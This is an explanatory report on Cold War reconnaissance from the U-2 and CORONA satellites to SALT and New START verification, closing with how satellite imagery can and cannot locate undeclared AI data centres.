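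The two governments had no agreed way to settle where an aircraft had been. In June 1955, the United States sued the Soviet Union in the International Court of Justice over another incident, but the Court removed the case from its list in March 1956. The Court's *Aerial Incident of October 7th, 1952* (1955) contains the application.

The United States also had a weak legal case for overflights. During the Korean War it could claim a right under the United Nations Charter to fly over Soviet bases in the Far East, because Soviet aircraft were supporting the other side. According to *Military Overflights over Soviet Union*, the armistice of July 1953 removed that justification, but Eisenhower continued the flights.

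Washington also had to be ready to lie about the overflights. Crews understood that their government would disown them if they came down, and Cooke recalls that pilots were to blame poor navigation or lack of oxygen. When Moscow protested, the standard American reply was that "if" there had been an overflight, it was a navigational error. Because of this secrecy, Austin's photographs could reassure only the few officials who saw them. Washington could not show them to the public without admitting where they came from.

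The Soviet government had particular reason to fear reconnaissance flights. German aircraft had made almost 500 before Germany invaded in June 1941, and Stalin had not objected. Time's *Diplomats at Work* (1956) reported that in July 1956 the Soviet ambassador complained that American aircraft from West Germany had entered Soviet airspace over the Baltic region four times in April. These may have been RB-57As like Cooke's, since he believed his colleagues had flown as far as Kaliningrad.

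Soviet forces also adapted. According to messages intercepted after Hillman's flight, the regional commander had lost his post and a second regiment of MiGs was on its way. By the spring of 1954, gunners near Kiev were firing at the right height and fighters could damage an RB-47E. That November, Eisenhower approved development of the U-2, which was to fly above 70,000 feet, out of reach of every Soviet defence then known.

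## How far did the U-2 settle the disputes over Soviet bombers and missiles?

The U-2 gave President Eisenhower good evidence that the Soviet Union had fewer heavy bombers than the US Air Force claimed. It did much less to settle the later dispute over missiles, because the flights covered too little of the country and analysts filled the gaps with guesses about what Soviet leaders wanted. Pedlow and Welzenbach (1992) recount this history from CIA records in *The Central Intelligence Agency and Overhead Reconnaissance*, an official CIA history that has since been declassified.

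### A civilian aircraft

The U-2 could fly 2,950 miles at about 72,000 feet. The committee that chose its targets wanted to know about Soviet long-range bombers, guided missiles and nuclear energy. Eisenhower gave the aircraft to the CIA because he feared that losing a military plane deep inside the Soviet Union could start a war. The pilots resigned from the Air Force and flew as civilians, with weather research as their cover story.

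GENETRIX, the Air Force's camera balloon project of early 1956, had already disappointed Eisenhower. Many of the balloons drifted too far south to cross the most important targets. The Air Force eventually recovered 46 camera packages, but only 34 held useful photographs, including some of an atomic energy complex at Dodonovo in Siberia. The Soviet government displayed captured balloons and cameras in Moscow, and in February Eisenhower stopped the launches.

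CIA officials worried that the row over the balloons would turn Eisenhower against the U-2 as well. They told him that Soviet radar would probably not track an aircraft at the U-2's altitude, and that no pilot would survive a crash. Both assurances were wrong. The first was based partly on tests against American radars, which were worse than Soviet ones at detecting high-flying aircraft. In May 1956 a new CIA study concluded that Soviet radar would detect the U-2, though it might not track it continuously. The study had little effect on the project's leaders.

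### Twenty-four flights

The first U-2 to enter Soviet airspace photographed Leningrad on 4 July 1956. Another flew past Moscow the next day, and three more flights followed on 9 and 10 July. Soviet radar detected the first two aircraft but lost them around Leningrad and Moscow. On 10 July the Soviet government protested, blaming a twin-engined American bomber. Its protest detailed the two routes but left out both cities. Washington replied that no American "military planes" had flown over the Soviet Union on those days, which was literally true.

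The U-2's film showed that Soviet fighters had tried to reach the aircraft. Interpreters found tiny images of MiGs far below, some climbing and others falling back towards the ground.

Eisenhower halted the flights when the protest arrived. He said Americans would react drastically if Soviet aircraft did the same to them, and he feared they would lose confidence in their government if they found out about the flights. When he later allowed more flights, he approved each one himself and sometimes crossed out part of a route in pencil.

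The CIA then tried to hide the aircraft from radar. Engineers strung wires with magnetic beads around it, which lowered its altitude by 1,500 feet, and glued radar-absorbing material to its skin. On a test flight in April 1957, the material made the engine overheat, and the pilot died after bailing out. Soviet radar still tracked the modified aircraft. After Moscow protested about a flight over the Soviet Far East in March 1958, Eisenhower allowed no more overflights for 16 months.

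U-2s made 24 deep flights over the Soviet Union between July 1956 and May 1960. Richelson (2002) gives the same total in *The U-2, OXCART, and the SR-71*. Eighteen of the flights took place before the end of 1957, and only six in the later years, when the argument about missiles was at its height. The flights photographed about 1.3 million square miles, or 15 per cent of the country.

### The bomber gap

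The "bomber gap" was the belief that the Soviet Union was overtaking the United States in long-range bombers. It began with sightings of the M-4 Bison, which Austin had looked for near Murmansk. Western observers first saw one in the spring of 1954. In the spring and summer of 1955 they reported more than 30, but they had seen the same ten aircraft several times, because the bombers flew out of sight during an air show, circled round and passed over again.

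The Air Force came to believe that the Soviet Union had almost 100 Bison bombers. Early in 1956 General Nathan Twining, the Air Force chief of staff, told a Senate committee that there were already more Bisons than American B-52s. He added that the Soviet lead would last for some time if Soviet factories built as many bombers as the Air Force predicted.

The flights of July 1956 tested the claim about existing bombers by photographing nine long-range bomber bases. Interpreters found no Bisons at any of them. The 5 July flight also photographed the Fili factory in Moscow, which built the Bison, and the airfield at Ramenskoye, where the Soviet air force tested it.

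The photographs of nine bases without Bisons were strong evidence against a large force spread over many bases but weak evidence against a small one. The Soviet Union did have some Bisons, but if it had had a hundred, many of them should have been at bases like these. In a hypothetical force with 20 bases and Bisons at four of them, a search of nine bases chosen at random would miss all four only about 7 per cent of the time. If Bisons were at just one base, the same search would miss them 55 per cent of the time.

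The planners had drawn the routes partly to look for Bisons, so finding none was stronger evidence than finding none at randomly chosen bases would have been. But the July flights covered only the western Soviet Union and would have missed bombers based further east.

The interpreters finished their first study of the film at the end of August. The White House then used the results to refuse Air Force requests for more B-52s. In November the CIA began giving out new, lower figures for Bison production, and these also drew on the U-2 photographs.

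Later estimates did not show the rapid build-up that Twining had feared. The State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid–1965* reprints a joint estimate by American intelligence agencies from August 1960, which put the Soviet force at 135 heavy bombers and tankers in mid-1960, rising to 150 a year later and falling to 100 by 1965. The figure of 135 is higher than the Air Force's 1956 claim, but it came four years later and covers all types of heavy bomber. The Air Force still expected more bombers from mid-1962 onward than the other agencies did. Photographs of airfields could not show how many aircraft Soviet leaders would decide to build.

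### The missile gap

The dispute over missiles was harder to settle. The Soviet Union announced its first successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957, and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. In December 1958 a Soviet delegate at a conference in Geneva said that ICBMs were in mass production. Two months later Neil McElroy, the US Secretary of Defense, told senators that the Soviet Union might have three times as many ICBMs as the United States in the early 1960s. Newspapers called this predicted Soviet lead the "missile gap".

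Between 29 May 1958 and 17 February 1959, the Soviet Union launched no ICBMs from its test range. The CIA correctly concluded that the missile had technical problems, while the Air Force thought the tests had stopped because the missile was ready for use. More photographs of the test range might not have settled the disagreement, because the range would have been quiet in either case.

A U-2 had found the range in August 1957. The planners didn't know exactly where it was, so the pilot followed the railway lines east of the Aral Sea. Dino Brugioni, a CIA analyst, named the place Tyuratam after a settlement he found on a German map from the Second World War. A second flight that month showed a single launch pad. No U-2 photographed the range again until July 1959, when it still had one pad and two more were under construction.

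These photographs covered only a missile test site. To find out whether the Soviet Union had missiles ready for war, the CIA had to look for bases elsewhere. In early 1960 Allen Dulles, the head of the CIA, proposed searching along railways. The first Soviet ICBM, which NATO called the SS-6, was so big that analysts thought it had to travel by train, and at Tyuratam the track ran up to the launch pad.

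A flight on 5 February 1960 found a new type of bomber at Kazan but no missile sites. The Air Force went on saying that the Soviet Union had deployed as many as 100 missiles. The Army, the Navy and the CIA doubted that it had deployed any, because nobody had found one.

The failure to find a base was weak evidence that none existed. U-2s had never photographed most of the country. Much of the film dated from 1957, so a base built in 1959 would not appear on it. Interpreters had never seen a finished SS-6 base and had only the test range as a guide. On 9 April 1960 a U-2 photographed a new pair of pads at Tyuratam served by road, which suggested that a new missile was coming. If the new missile could travel by road, a search along the railways might miss its bases. A checker looking for undeclared data centres would face the same difficulty if operators began building them in a new way.

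Pedlow and Welzenbach credit the U-2 with showing that the Soviet Union was not rushing to build ICBMs, and they quote Dulles telling Congress this in May 1960. But the joint estimate of August 1960 shows that the question was still open. The agencies could not identify any operational launch sites outside the test range, yet they forecast a force of hundreds of missiles. They based the forecasts partly on Soviet strategic ideas and on what they knew of Soviet military production. They also tried to calculate how many missiles the Soviet Union would need to destroy American bomber bases, but the answers varied too much to be useful.

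The Army's intelligence chief objected in a footnote, printed in the State Department edition, that much of the direct evidence pointed to few missiles and that dismissing it as insufficient led to "unrealistic over-estimation". He was right that the forecasts were too high, but the Army's own forecast was also too high.

The CIA (1961) explained in an annex to its June 1961 estimate that its bomber figures rested mainly on good information about production and about which units had which aircraft. Its missile figures relied much more on indirect evidence and ideas about Soviet military thinking.

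### What the CORONA satellites added

CORONA was the first American programme to photograph the Soviet Union from orbit. Its satellites dropped their film in parachute capsules, which aircraft caught in mid-air. The first successful mission, in August 1960, covered more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights combined. The early pictures were much coarser than the U-2's and showed nothing smaller than about 40 feet across, but missile bases are far bigger than that.

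The estimates changed sharply within about a year. The CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) list the agencies' 1960 forecasts. The State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) reprints the joint estimate of September 1961, which replaced those forecasts.

| Estimate of Soviet ICBM launchers | 1961 | Mid-1963 |
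|---|---|---|
| CIA, 1960 | 150 | 400 |
| Air Force, 1960 | 200 | 700 |
| Army and Navy, 1960 | 50 | 200 |
| Joint estimate, September 1961 | 10–25 | 75–125 |
| Air Force dissent, September 1961 | about 50 | about 250 |

The estimates had begun to fall before September. According to Gresham, the joint estimate of June 1961 put the force at 50 to 100 missiles. Even the Army and Navy's forecast, the lowest from 1960, was at least twice the September figure.

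Censors have removed the source of the new evidence from the published text of the September estimate, but they left in a statement that coverage of the suspected areas had improved greatly since mid-1960. The U-2 flights had ended by then, so CORONA must have accounted for much of the improvement. Gresham reports that the estimate also used material from Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer who spied for the West.

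The agencies had now positively identified missile bases in the field for the first time. They listed five confirmed or possible ICBM complexes, including two, at Yoshkar-Ola and Kostroma, in places they had not suspected. Many of the places they had suspected had no ICBM complex. The agencies had also learned that bases in the field closely resembled the launch areas at the test ranges, so interpreters had a better idea of what to look for.

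The September estimate still left room for error. The agencies judged that they had good coverage of just over half of the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be, and they set the top of their range at 25 launchers to allow for any bases they had missed. According to the State Department edition's summary of its dissent, the Air Force thought the Soviet Union already had about 50 launchers and would keep deploying its first ICBM until a better one was ready.

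Although the new evidence reduced some other estimates, the one for medium-range missiles (which could reach Europe but not the United States) stayed at about 250 to 300 launchers, and the agencies became more confident in it. They had firmly identified about 50 sites with some 200 launch pads in the western Soviet Union. They had previously thought these missiles moved with mobile units, but most turned out to use fixed sites.

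Better photographs did not make the agencies good at forecasting. The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development* concludes that forecasts in the 1960s tended to be too low because analysts did not realise how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or overtake the United States.

### Evidence the President could not publish

Eisenhower could use the photographs to resist demands for more bombers and missiles, but he could not publish them without admitting to the overflights, as with Austin's pictures. Soviet radar operators already knew about many of the flights, so the secrecy mainly hid them from Americans. Dulles told a few senior members of Congress about the U-2 in February 1956, and hardly anyone else in Congress officially knew about it for the next four years.

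The rest of Congress had no way to judge the CIA's figures. In November 1956 the agency lowered its figures for Bison production because of U-2 photographs, but officials could not tell these members why. Some suspected that the White House had ordered the change to save money. Others wondered whether the old figures had been inflated to win the Air Force a bigger budget.

The same thing happened with missiles. In January 1960 Dulles, the Secretary of Defense and General Twining each gave the Senate a different number of Soviet missiles. Dulles had evidence from the overflights but, when sharply questioned, could not explain where his figure came from. A year earlier McElroy had argued for more flights because he thought only something like photographs would convince the critics. To convince them, Eisenhower would have had to make the photographs public.

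Publishing the U-2 photographs might have ended the argument about bombers, since anyone could understand a picture of an airfield with no Bison bombers on it. It would have helped less with missiles, because pictures of empty countryside could not rule out a missile base somewhere else.

Secrecy also hurt the CIA's own work. Its security office restricted the photographs to people in particular posts and kept them out of CIA publications, so many analysts worked without information that would have improved their estimates.

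### The loss of Powers's aircraft

By early 1960 the flights had become much more dangerous. In March, Air Force experts warned the CIA that a new Soviet anti-aircraft missile, the SA-2, would probably hit a U-2 at 70,000 feet if the missile crew had enough warning. Soviet radar detected the 9 April flight very early, but the defences failed to stop it and Moscow did not protest. George Kistiakowsky, Eisenhower's science adviser, later said the silence was virtually an invitation to repeat the flight.

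Eisenhower was due to meet Khrushchev at a summit in Paris on 16 May. In February he had told his advisers that his reputation for honesty was his greatest asset there, and that he could lose it if the Soviets displayed a captured U-2 in Moscow. He nevertheless approved one more flight, provided that it took place by 1 May.

The pilot, Francis Gary Powers, was to fly from Pakistan to Norway on what would have been the first flight across the whole Soviet Union. The route was meant to cover suspected missile sites in the north, including Yur'ya and Plesetsk, both among the five ICBM complexes in the estimate of September 1961. If Powers had reached them, he might have brought back the first pictures of an ICBM base outside the test range.

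Powers took off on 1 May, a Soviet holiday with little other air traffic to confuse the radar operators. They picked him up before he crossed the border. Near Sverdlovsk an SA-2 missile exploded just behind his aircraft at 70,500 feet. Another missile from the same salvo hit a Soviet fighter that was chasing him. Powers parachuted to the ground, where Soviet officials captured him.

CIA officials assumed that Powers was dead and kept to the weather story. On 3 May NASA announced that one of its research aircraft was missing after a flight over Turkey. On 5 May Khrushchev revealed that his forces had shot down a spy plane, but he did not mention the pilot. NASA and the State Department repeated the weather story. On 7 May Khrushchev announced that Powers was alive and had admitted to spying. Two of Eisenhower's scientific advisers, James Killian and Edwin Land, had suggested in 1956 that if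 a U-2 came down, the government should simply say that it was guarding against surprise attack, but nobody had followed up the idea.

Eisenhower took full responsibility on 11 May. In Paris, Khrushchev demanded an apology. Eisenhower replied that the overflights had stopped and would not resume, but refused to apologise, and the summit broke up. His planned visit to the Soviet Union never took place.

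No U-2 flew over the Soviet Union again. In July the Japanese government asked the United States to remove the U-2s based in Japan, and the CIA also stopped flying them from Turkey. The U-2's faster successor, the A-12, never flew over the Soviet Union either, partly because satellites could by then photograph the country without risking a pilot. The U-2 remained useful elsewhere. In October 1962, as Richelson recounts, one photographed the medium-range missiles the Soviet Union was installing in Cuba.

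## How did reconnaissance become an accepted way to verify treaties?

A year before the first U-2 crossed the Soviet border, President Eisenhower asked the Soviet government to allow such flights openly. It refused, but in 1972 the two governments signed agreements that relied on each side watching the other, mainly by satellite, and both promised not to interfere with this monitoring.

### Eisenhower's offer

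At a summit in Geneva on 21 July 1955, Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange complete plans of their military establishments and let each other photograph their whole territory from the air and take the pictures home to study. The proposal became known as Open Skies. In his *Statement on Disarmament Presented at the Geneva Conference* (1955), Eisenhower presented it as protection against surprise attack and a first step towards disarmament. He also admitted that his government knew of no inspection method that could make certain a country had given up its nuclear weapons, and said that many earlier disarmament proposals went further than inspection could support.

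Khrushchev rejected the plan at the buffet that evening. Charles Bohlen, the American ambassador in Moscow, described the Soviet reaction as "100 percent negative" in his *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet, Palais des Nations, Geneva* (1955). Khrushchev said the plan would only help the two intelligence services confirm the scraps of information they already had. He said it would not reduce armaments and might even let them grow. Eisenhower told Marshal Zhukov, the Soviet wartime commander, that during the war he would surely have given a great many rubles for good aerial photographs of the enemy. Zhukov and Khrushchev said this was true, but only in wartime.

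Khrushchev's objection had merit because Open Skies set no limit on any weapon, so the photographs would have been intelligence rather than verification, at least until a treaty followed. *From U-2 to CORONA* (Sislin and Caddell, 2017) suggests that he may also have wanted to hide Soviet weakness. U-2 photographs later showed no sign of the large bomber force that the US Air Force feared.

In December 1955 the United Nations General Assembly voted 56 to 7 to give priority to Open Skies and to a Soviet plan for inspectors on the ground, according to an American chronology published by the advocacy group ICAAD. Soviet premier Nikolai Bulganin rejected aerial inspection again in February 1956.

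### Why satellites met less resistance

The law on aircraft was clear, because the Chicago Convention of 1944 gives every state "complete and exclusive sovereignty" over the airspace above its territory. The Soviet Union did not join the convention until 1970, but it insisted on the principle from the start. The convention does not define how high airspace extends. According to Sislin and Caddell, lawyers later proposed boundaries at heights from 12 miles to infinity.

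The Soviet Union weakened its own position in October 1957 by launching Sputnik, which passed over many countries without their permission. Four days later Donald Quarles, the US Deputy Secretary of Defense, told Eisenhower with some satisfaction that Sputnik had established the international character of orbital space. According to a paper released by the National Reconnaissance Office, Soviet lawyers needed a theory that allowed Sputnik but banned spying from orbit. If sovereignty extended upwards without limit, Sputnik had violated the sovereignty of every country it passed over. One Soviet scholar argued that Sputnik did not fly over other countries, because the countries rotated beneath it.

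American officials compared a satellite to a ship on the high seas, from which anyone may lawfully look at a foreign coast. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Surveillance from Space* describes this argument and the Soviet reply that such observation was espionage. In 1963 the Soviet delegation at the United Nations sought a ban on collecting intelligence by satellite.

In private Khrushchev was much more relaxed about satellites. At the Paris summit of May 1960, while demanding an apology for the U-2, he told President de Gaulle of France that only aircraft "with a man in" them concerned him. In July 1962 he told the American ambassador that he had seen Soviet satellite pictures of airfields and factories. He said they did not show what the aircraft were for or what the factories made, and that a country could always conceal essential information. In 1964 an American intelligence official suspected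 that Moscow might be withholding public acceptance of satellites as a bargaining chip.

Sislin and Caddell conclude that both governments tolerated satellites because they expected to gain more from free use of space than they would lose. The Soviet Union had its own photographic satellites by 1962, so a ban would have deprived it of intelligence too. Satellites were also harder to protest about than aircraft, because Soviet radar could not at first track the American ones and there was no pilot to put on trial. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 settled part of the legal question by ruling out claims of sovereignty in outer space, though it did not mention reconnaissance.

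### The clauses of 1972

On 26 May 1972, President Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, signed two agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited defences against missiles, and the Interim Agreement limited launchers for long-range missiles. According to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, intensive research had gone into ways of checking an agreement without access to the other side's territory.

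The two agreements have almost identical verification clauses. The University of Minnesota Human Rights Library reprints those of the ABM Treaty, and the Aerospace Corporation (2021) those of the Interim Agreement. They contain three undertakings:

- Each party will use the national technical means at its disposal to check compliance, in a manner consistent with international law.
- Neither party will interfere with the other's national technical means when the other uses them in this way.
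- Neither party will use deliberate concealment that impedes verification by these means.

The reference to international law mattered because flying an aircraft over a country without its permission was still illegal. The clauses therefore protected satellites but would not have protected another U-2 flight.

The ban on concealment addressed the weakness Khrushchev had pointed out in 1962, but the Interim Agreement did not require either side to change its current construction, assembly, conversion or overhaul practices. A shipyard that already assembled submarines under a roof could continue to do so, but putting a new roof over a missile site to hide it from satellites would have breached the agreement.

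Neither agreement defined "national technical means". Ulrich, Bidwell and colleagues explain in *Public and National Technical Means in the Digital Age* that the negotiators left the term vague on purpose, which gave both sides flexibility in how they monitored. The vagueness also protected secrets. A government that did not know exactly what the other side could see had to be more careful about cheating.

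### Limits on what satellites could count

The Interim Agreement limited missile silos and the launch tubes on submarines, because satellites could help count both. Morić and Korda (2025), in *Inspections without Inspectors*, explain why a silo is hard to hide. The silo for an American Minuteman missile is about 80 feet deep and 25 feet across. The volume of earth that the builders have to dig out is:

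π × 12.5² × 80 ≈ 39,000 cubic feet, or about 1,100 cubic metres

Digging a missile silo leaves a large heap of earth and requires special equipment. In 2021, independent analysts using satellite images found hundreds of new silos in northern China within two months. Submarines spend time in port, and a small number of well-known yards build them.

Reconnaissance could not show how many warheads a missile carried, because a closed silo looks the same whether the missile inside has one warhead or ten. So a limit on silos left both sides free to put more warheads on each missile, and they did so on a large scale in the 1970s.

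SALT II, signed in 1979, partly closed this gap by using flight tests, which each side could monitor from a distance. It counted the American Trident C-4 missile as carrying seven warheads because that was the most the United States had released in a test. A protocol also temporarily banned mobile launchers for intercontinental missiles, which are harder to count because they move. The US Senate never ratified SALT II, but both sides observed it until 1986, relying on satellites and other intelligence. Morić and Korda say in passing that the SALT agreements provided for short-notice inspections, but this seems to be a mistake, at least for the 1972 agreements, which relied on national technical means.

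Satellites could photograph the construction of a silo, but its purpose was harder to establish. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification*, a hostile account of the talks, discusses new Soviet silos that Moscow said were for launch control, not missiles. The Interim Agreement provided for a joint body, the Standing Consultative Commission, where the two sides could discuss how the agreement was working.

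### Inspectors and counting rules

The two countries accepted inspectors later, and in stages. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, notes that they allowed inspections of intermediate-range missiles, under the 1987 treaty, before inspections of long-range ones. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 extended inspections to long-range weapons, and New START, which took effect in 2011, continued them.

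These treaties also required cooperative measures, which are steps a state takes so that others' remote sensors can see more. Under START, the United States cut up B-52 bombers and left the pieces in the open for Soviet, and later Russian, satellites to photograph. New START required the pieces to stay on view for at least 60 days. To eliminate a silo, a state could remove the door, dig out the hole and fill it in. Data centre owners could take similar steps.

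Inspectors chose a missile at a base, and the host uncovered its front section so they could count the warheads. A shroud hid the warheads' design, so the inspectors counted the bumps in the shroud and compared the total with the number the host had declared. Each side could make up to 18 inspections a year, ten of them at bases with deployed weapons.

New START used a much simpler counting rule for bombers. The negotiators arbitrarily counted each bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. The treaty allowed each side 700 deployed missiles and bombers and 1,550 deployed warheads. The table applies the bomber rule to a hypothetical force in which each submarine missile carries four warheads and each bomber can carry 16.

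| Weapon | Number | Warheads under the treaty | Warheads on an ordinary day | Warheads with bombers loaded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles | 400 | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| Submarine missiles | 240 | 960 | 960 | 960 |
| Bombers | 60 | 60 | 0 | 960 |
| Total | 700 | 1,420 | 1,360 | 2,320 |

The treaty total is wrong on an ordinary day, when the bombers' weapons are in storage, and far too low if the bombers are loaded. But satellites can count 60 bombers without anyone looking inside a bomb bay. The missiles are harder to check. If the state secretly put a fifth warhead on each submarine missile, its treaty total would rise by 240 to 1,660, over the limit, but an ordinary satellite picture would look the same.

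Baker finds no known major failure in the strongest of these verification systems, which combined satellites, declarations and inspections. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because a violation that went undetected would not appear in the record.

### The Open Skies Treaty

Eisenhower's idea returned at the end of the Cold War, when members of NATO and former members of the Warsaw Pact signed the Treaty on Open Skies in March 1992. The treaty came into force in 2002. Each member had to accept a quota of unarmed observation flights over its whole territory at short notice, with its own officials on board. The treaty limited the cameras to a resolution of 30 centimetres, and any member could obtain copies of the pictures.

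The Open Skies Treaty was most useful to countries without good reconnaissance satellites, since American satellites already showed more than the permitted cameras could. But unlike the U-2's pictures, the treaty's were ones governments could share without revealing a secret source.

The United States withdrew from the Open Skies Treaty in November 2020, accusing Russia of breaking it by restricting flights, including over Kaliningrad. Russia withdrew in December 2021, saying the remaining members had not guaranteed to keep pictures of Russia from the United States. The treaty remains in force among the other members, without the two countries Eisenhower had in mind.

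### US-Russian verification in 2026

Most of the verification system built up since 1972 no longer operates. Edward Ifft describes its last years in *Life without the New START Treaty* (European Leadership Network, 2026). Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic, and Russia refused to resume them in 2022. In 2023 Russia also stopped exchanging data. Before that, the two sides had sent about 2,000 notifications a year. New START expired on 5 February 2026 with nothing to replace it.

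Russia had offered to respect New START's main limits for another year, but the offer did not include verification (Federation of American Scientists, *The Aftermath*). The United States never formally replied. A few days after the treaty expired, Russia's foreign minister said Russia would stay within the limits for as long as the United States did (Liang 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). The United States wants any new agreement to cover China as well, but China has refused to join disarmament talks at this stage.

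Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen, China, on 19 November 2026. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported that they promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable. In December there were still no negotiations, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026).

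Satellites are now the main source of information for checking Russian forces. Ifft considers national technical means effective for silos, submarines and heavy bombers, but says monitoring of deployed warheads is getting worse without inspections. He adds that the end of New START removed its ban on interfering with the other side's satellites. Losing that ban could be dangerous even if nobody is cheating. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* warns that if an early-warning satellite now goes blind or detects interference, analysts could suspect an attack is under way.

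### Morić and Korda's proposal

Igor Morić, a physicist at Princeton University, and Matt Korda, of the Federation of American Scientists, published their proposal three months before New START expired. They wanted the United States and Russia to keep the treaty's limits and replace inspectors with what they call "cooperative technical means". Besides leaving the other's satellites alone, each state would deliberately display its weapons to them. The agreement could be informal, which would avoid the need for ratification.

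The two countries would first resume exchanging data and renew their promise not to interfere with satellites. The inspecting country could then choose a silo and name a time, and the host would open the door as a satellite passed over. The host would open the hatches of submarines in port in the same way. Bombers and mobile launchers would carry large codes or other markings that satellites could read.

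Warheads could have a counting rule like the one for bombers. Alternatively, the host could remove the nose cover from a chosen missile and let a satellite photograph the warheads underneath. Morić and Korda argue that remote checks would disrupt bases less than visits do, so an agreement could allow more of them. If a state had overloaded one missile in twenty and each check examined one missile chosen at random, ten checks a year would have about a 40 per cent chance of finding at least one overloaded missile (1 − 0.95¹⁰), and sixty would have about a 95 per cent chance.

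A host country could cheat between satellite passes, because anyone can predict an orbit. Loading a Russian SS-18 missile into its silo takes about 12 hours, so satellites would have to pass more often than every 12 hours. Radar satellites would help because they work at night and through cloud. Analysts can also compare two radar images of the same ground to detect tracks that vehicles left in between. The host could lay metal chains across the access roads to warhead stores, and a truck that moved them would leave a visible change.

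The best commercial images, with a resolution of about 30 centimetres, may not be good enough for some of these checks. Morić and Korda could not tell whether one picture of a submarine with open hatches showed missile canisters or protective seals. Government satellites take sharper pictures. A secret picture that President Trump posted in 2019 showed that American satellites could reach a resolution of 10 centimetres or better. But governments can publish commercial pictures without giving away secrets.

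Morić and Korda acknowledge that a satellite could count the objects on top of a missile but could not tell a nuclear warhead from a decoy, so the count would only be a maximum. Satellites would also probably miss the movement of a few weapons. At first they would be less likely than inspectors to detect a violation, though Morić and Korda expect the gap to narrow as analysts learn each base's routine. Much also depends on the host's cooperation, since a satellite cannot see into a closed silo. They regard a refusal to cooperate as a better warning sign than most of what inspectors find, because inspections rarely uncover violations directly.

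They cite an American government assessment from January 2025 as evidence that remote monitoring works. It concluded with high confidence that Russia had not gone far above New START's limits, although inspections had stopped years earlier. They infer that satellites could have detected a large violation. But if Russia was complying, the assessment didn't test this, because there was no large violation to detect. American analysts also had the results of earlier inspections and more than a decade of Russian declarations, so they started out knowing where the launchers were and what they looked like.

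## Can an undeclared data centre be found from above?

Unlike the analysts who monitor Russian missile launchers, someone looking for an undeclared data centre has no list of places to watch. Analysts working from public sources have located many of the world's largest AI data centres in satellite images, but they usually knew where to look from a news report, permit or company statement. Without such a lead the search is much harder, and a site that draws less than about 10 megawatts may not stand out in images.

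### What analysts look for

From above, a data centre is a large, flat-roofed building that could easily be a warehouse or a factory. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three kinds of equipment that, in combination, set it apart:

- Cooling equipment. AI chips give off so much heat that the machinery for removing it usually extends onto the roof or the ground outside. It looks like rows of rectangular units with fans on top.
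- Backup generators. These are usually diesel engines in long boxes, lined up beside the building.
- A substation, where electricity arrives from the grid. American substations are mostly open yards, while Chinese ones are often inside a plain building with cables coming out.

Some sites also have gas turbines with round exhaust stacks. A warehouse of the same size would instead have lorries and loading bays around its edges, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

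Epoch AI's searches usually start with text. For example, its researchers read that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi. They looked over satellite images of the county and noticed a large area of freshly cleared land. The new buildings there matched an Amazon data centre they had already identified in Indiana. While looking for one of Meta's sites in Ohio, they also came across Amazon and Microsoft sites.

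Permits supply much of the detail. American data centres normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application often gives the address, the owner and the number of buildings planned.

A search without leads would have to cover far more ground. The free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites have a resolution of 10 metres, which is enough to show cleared land and new roofs but not fans. Recognising the details of cooling equipment takes a resolution of about 30 centimetres. Commercial images cost between $15 and several hundred dollars per square kilometre. China covers about 9.6 million square kilometres, so one look at the whole country would cost:

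9.6 million × $15 = $144 million

That is the price for the cheapest pictures, which would probably not be sharp enough. A government with its own satellites would not have to pay it, but someone would still have to examine the images. Searching in stages makes more sense, using coarse images to find new construction and sharp ones to examine only those places.

### Ajman and Memphis

The Federation's 2026 report closely studies two sites, one under construction at Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, and one already running in Memphis, Tennessee. Its author, a trained imagery analyst who had also worked on Epoch AI's map, compared pictures of each site with what companies and officials had said about it.

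On 15 October 2024 Khazna, the developer at Ajman, announced it had broken ground on a 100-megawatt data centre. A Sentinel-2 image from the day before supports this by showing the outline of the site and disturbed earth. In April 2025 Khazna said the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month shows unfinished foundations, and the steelwork was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but its schedule also slipped. It first promised to open the site by the third quarter of 2025, and later gave December 2026 for the first phase alone.

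An image from May 2024, five months before the announcement, shows two fenced construction yards and some storage units on the same site. Nothing in the image suggests a data centre. The analyst could identify the yards' purpose only because Khazna later said what it was building there.

xAI had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at its Colossus site in Memphis. Photographs from a commissioned flight showed 35 by April 2025. After residents complained, xAI began to remove the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October shows 12, within a new permit's limit of 15. This was verification in the strict sense, because the photographs could be checked against a permitted number.

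In a report, the Federation of American Scientists concludes that ordinary satellite images are best for following construction at a known data centre and not well suited to finding unknown ones. The report deals mainly with sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, and even these can look too generic to recognise. Designs vary between companies and countries, a nearby substation may serve somebody else, and cloud can block the view. Smaller data centres may occupy ordinary commercial buildings.

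### How much of the world's AI compute is on the map?

Public mapping of AI data centres has grown quickly. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* mapped 13 American sites that held about 15 per cent of the AI compute manufacturers had delivered worldwide. By July 2026 the map covered more than 60 sites and 27 per cent (Amanda Liang, *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, 2026). Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gives 86 sites and 44 per cent for September, and the latest estimate, for 3 December 2026, is 46 per cent.

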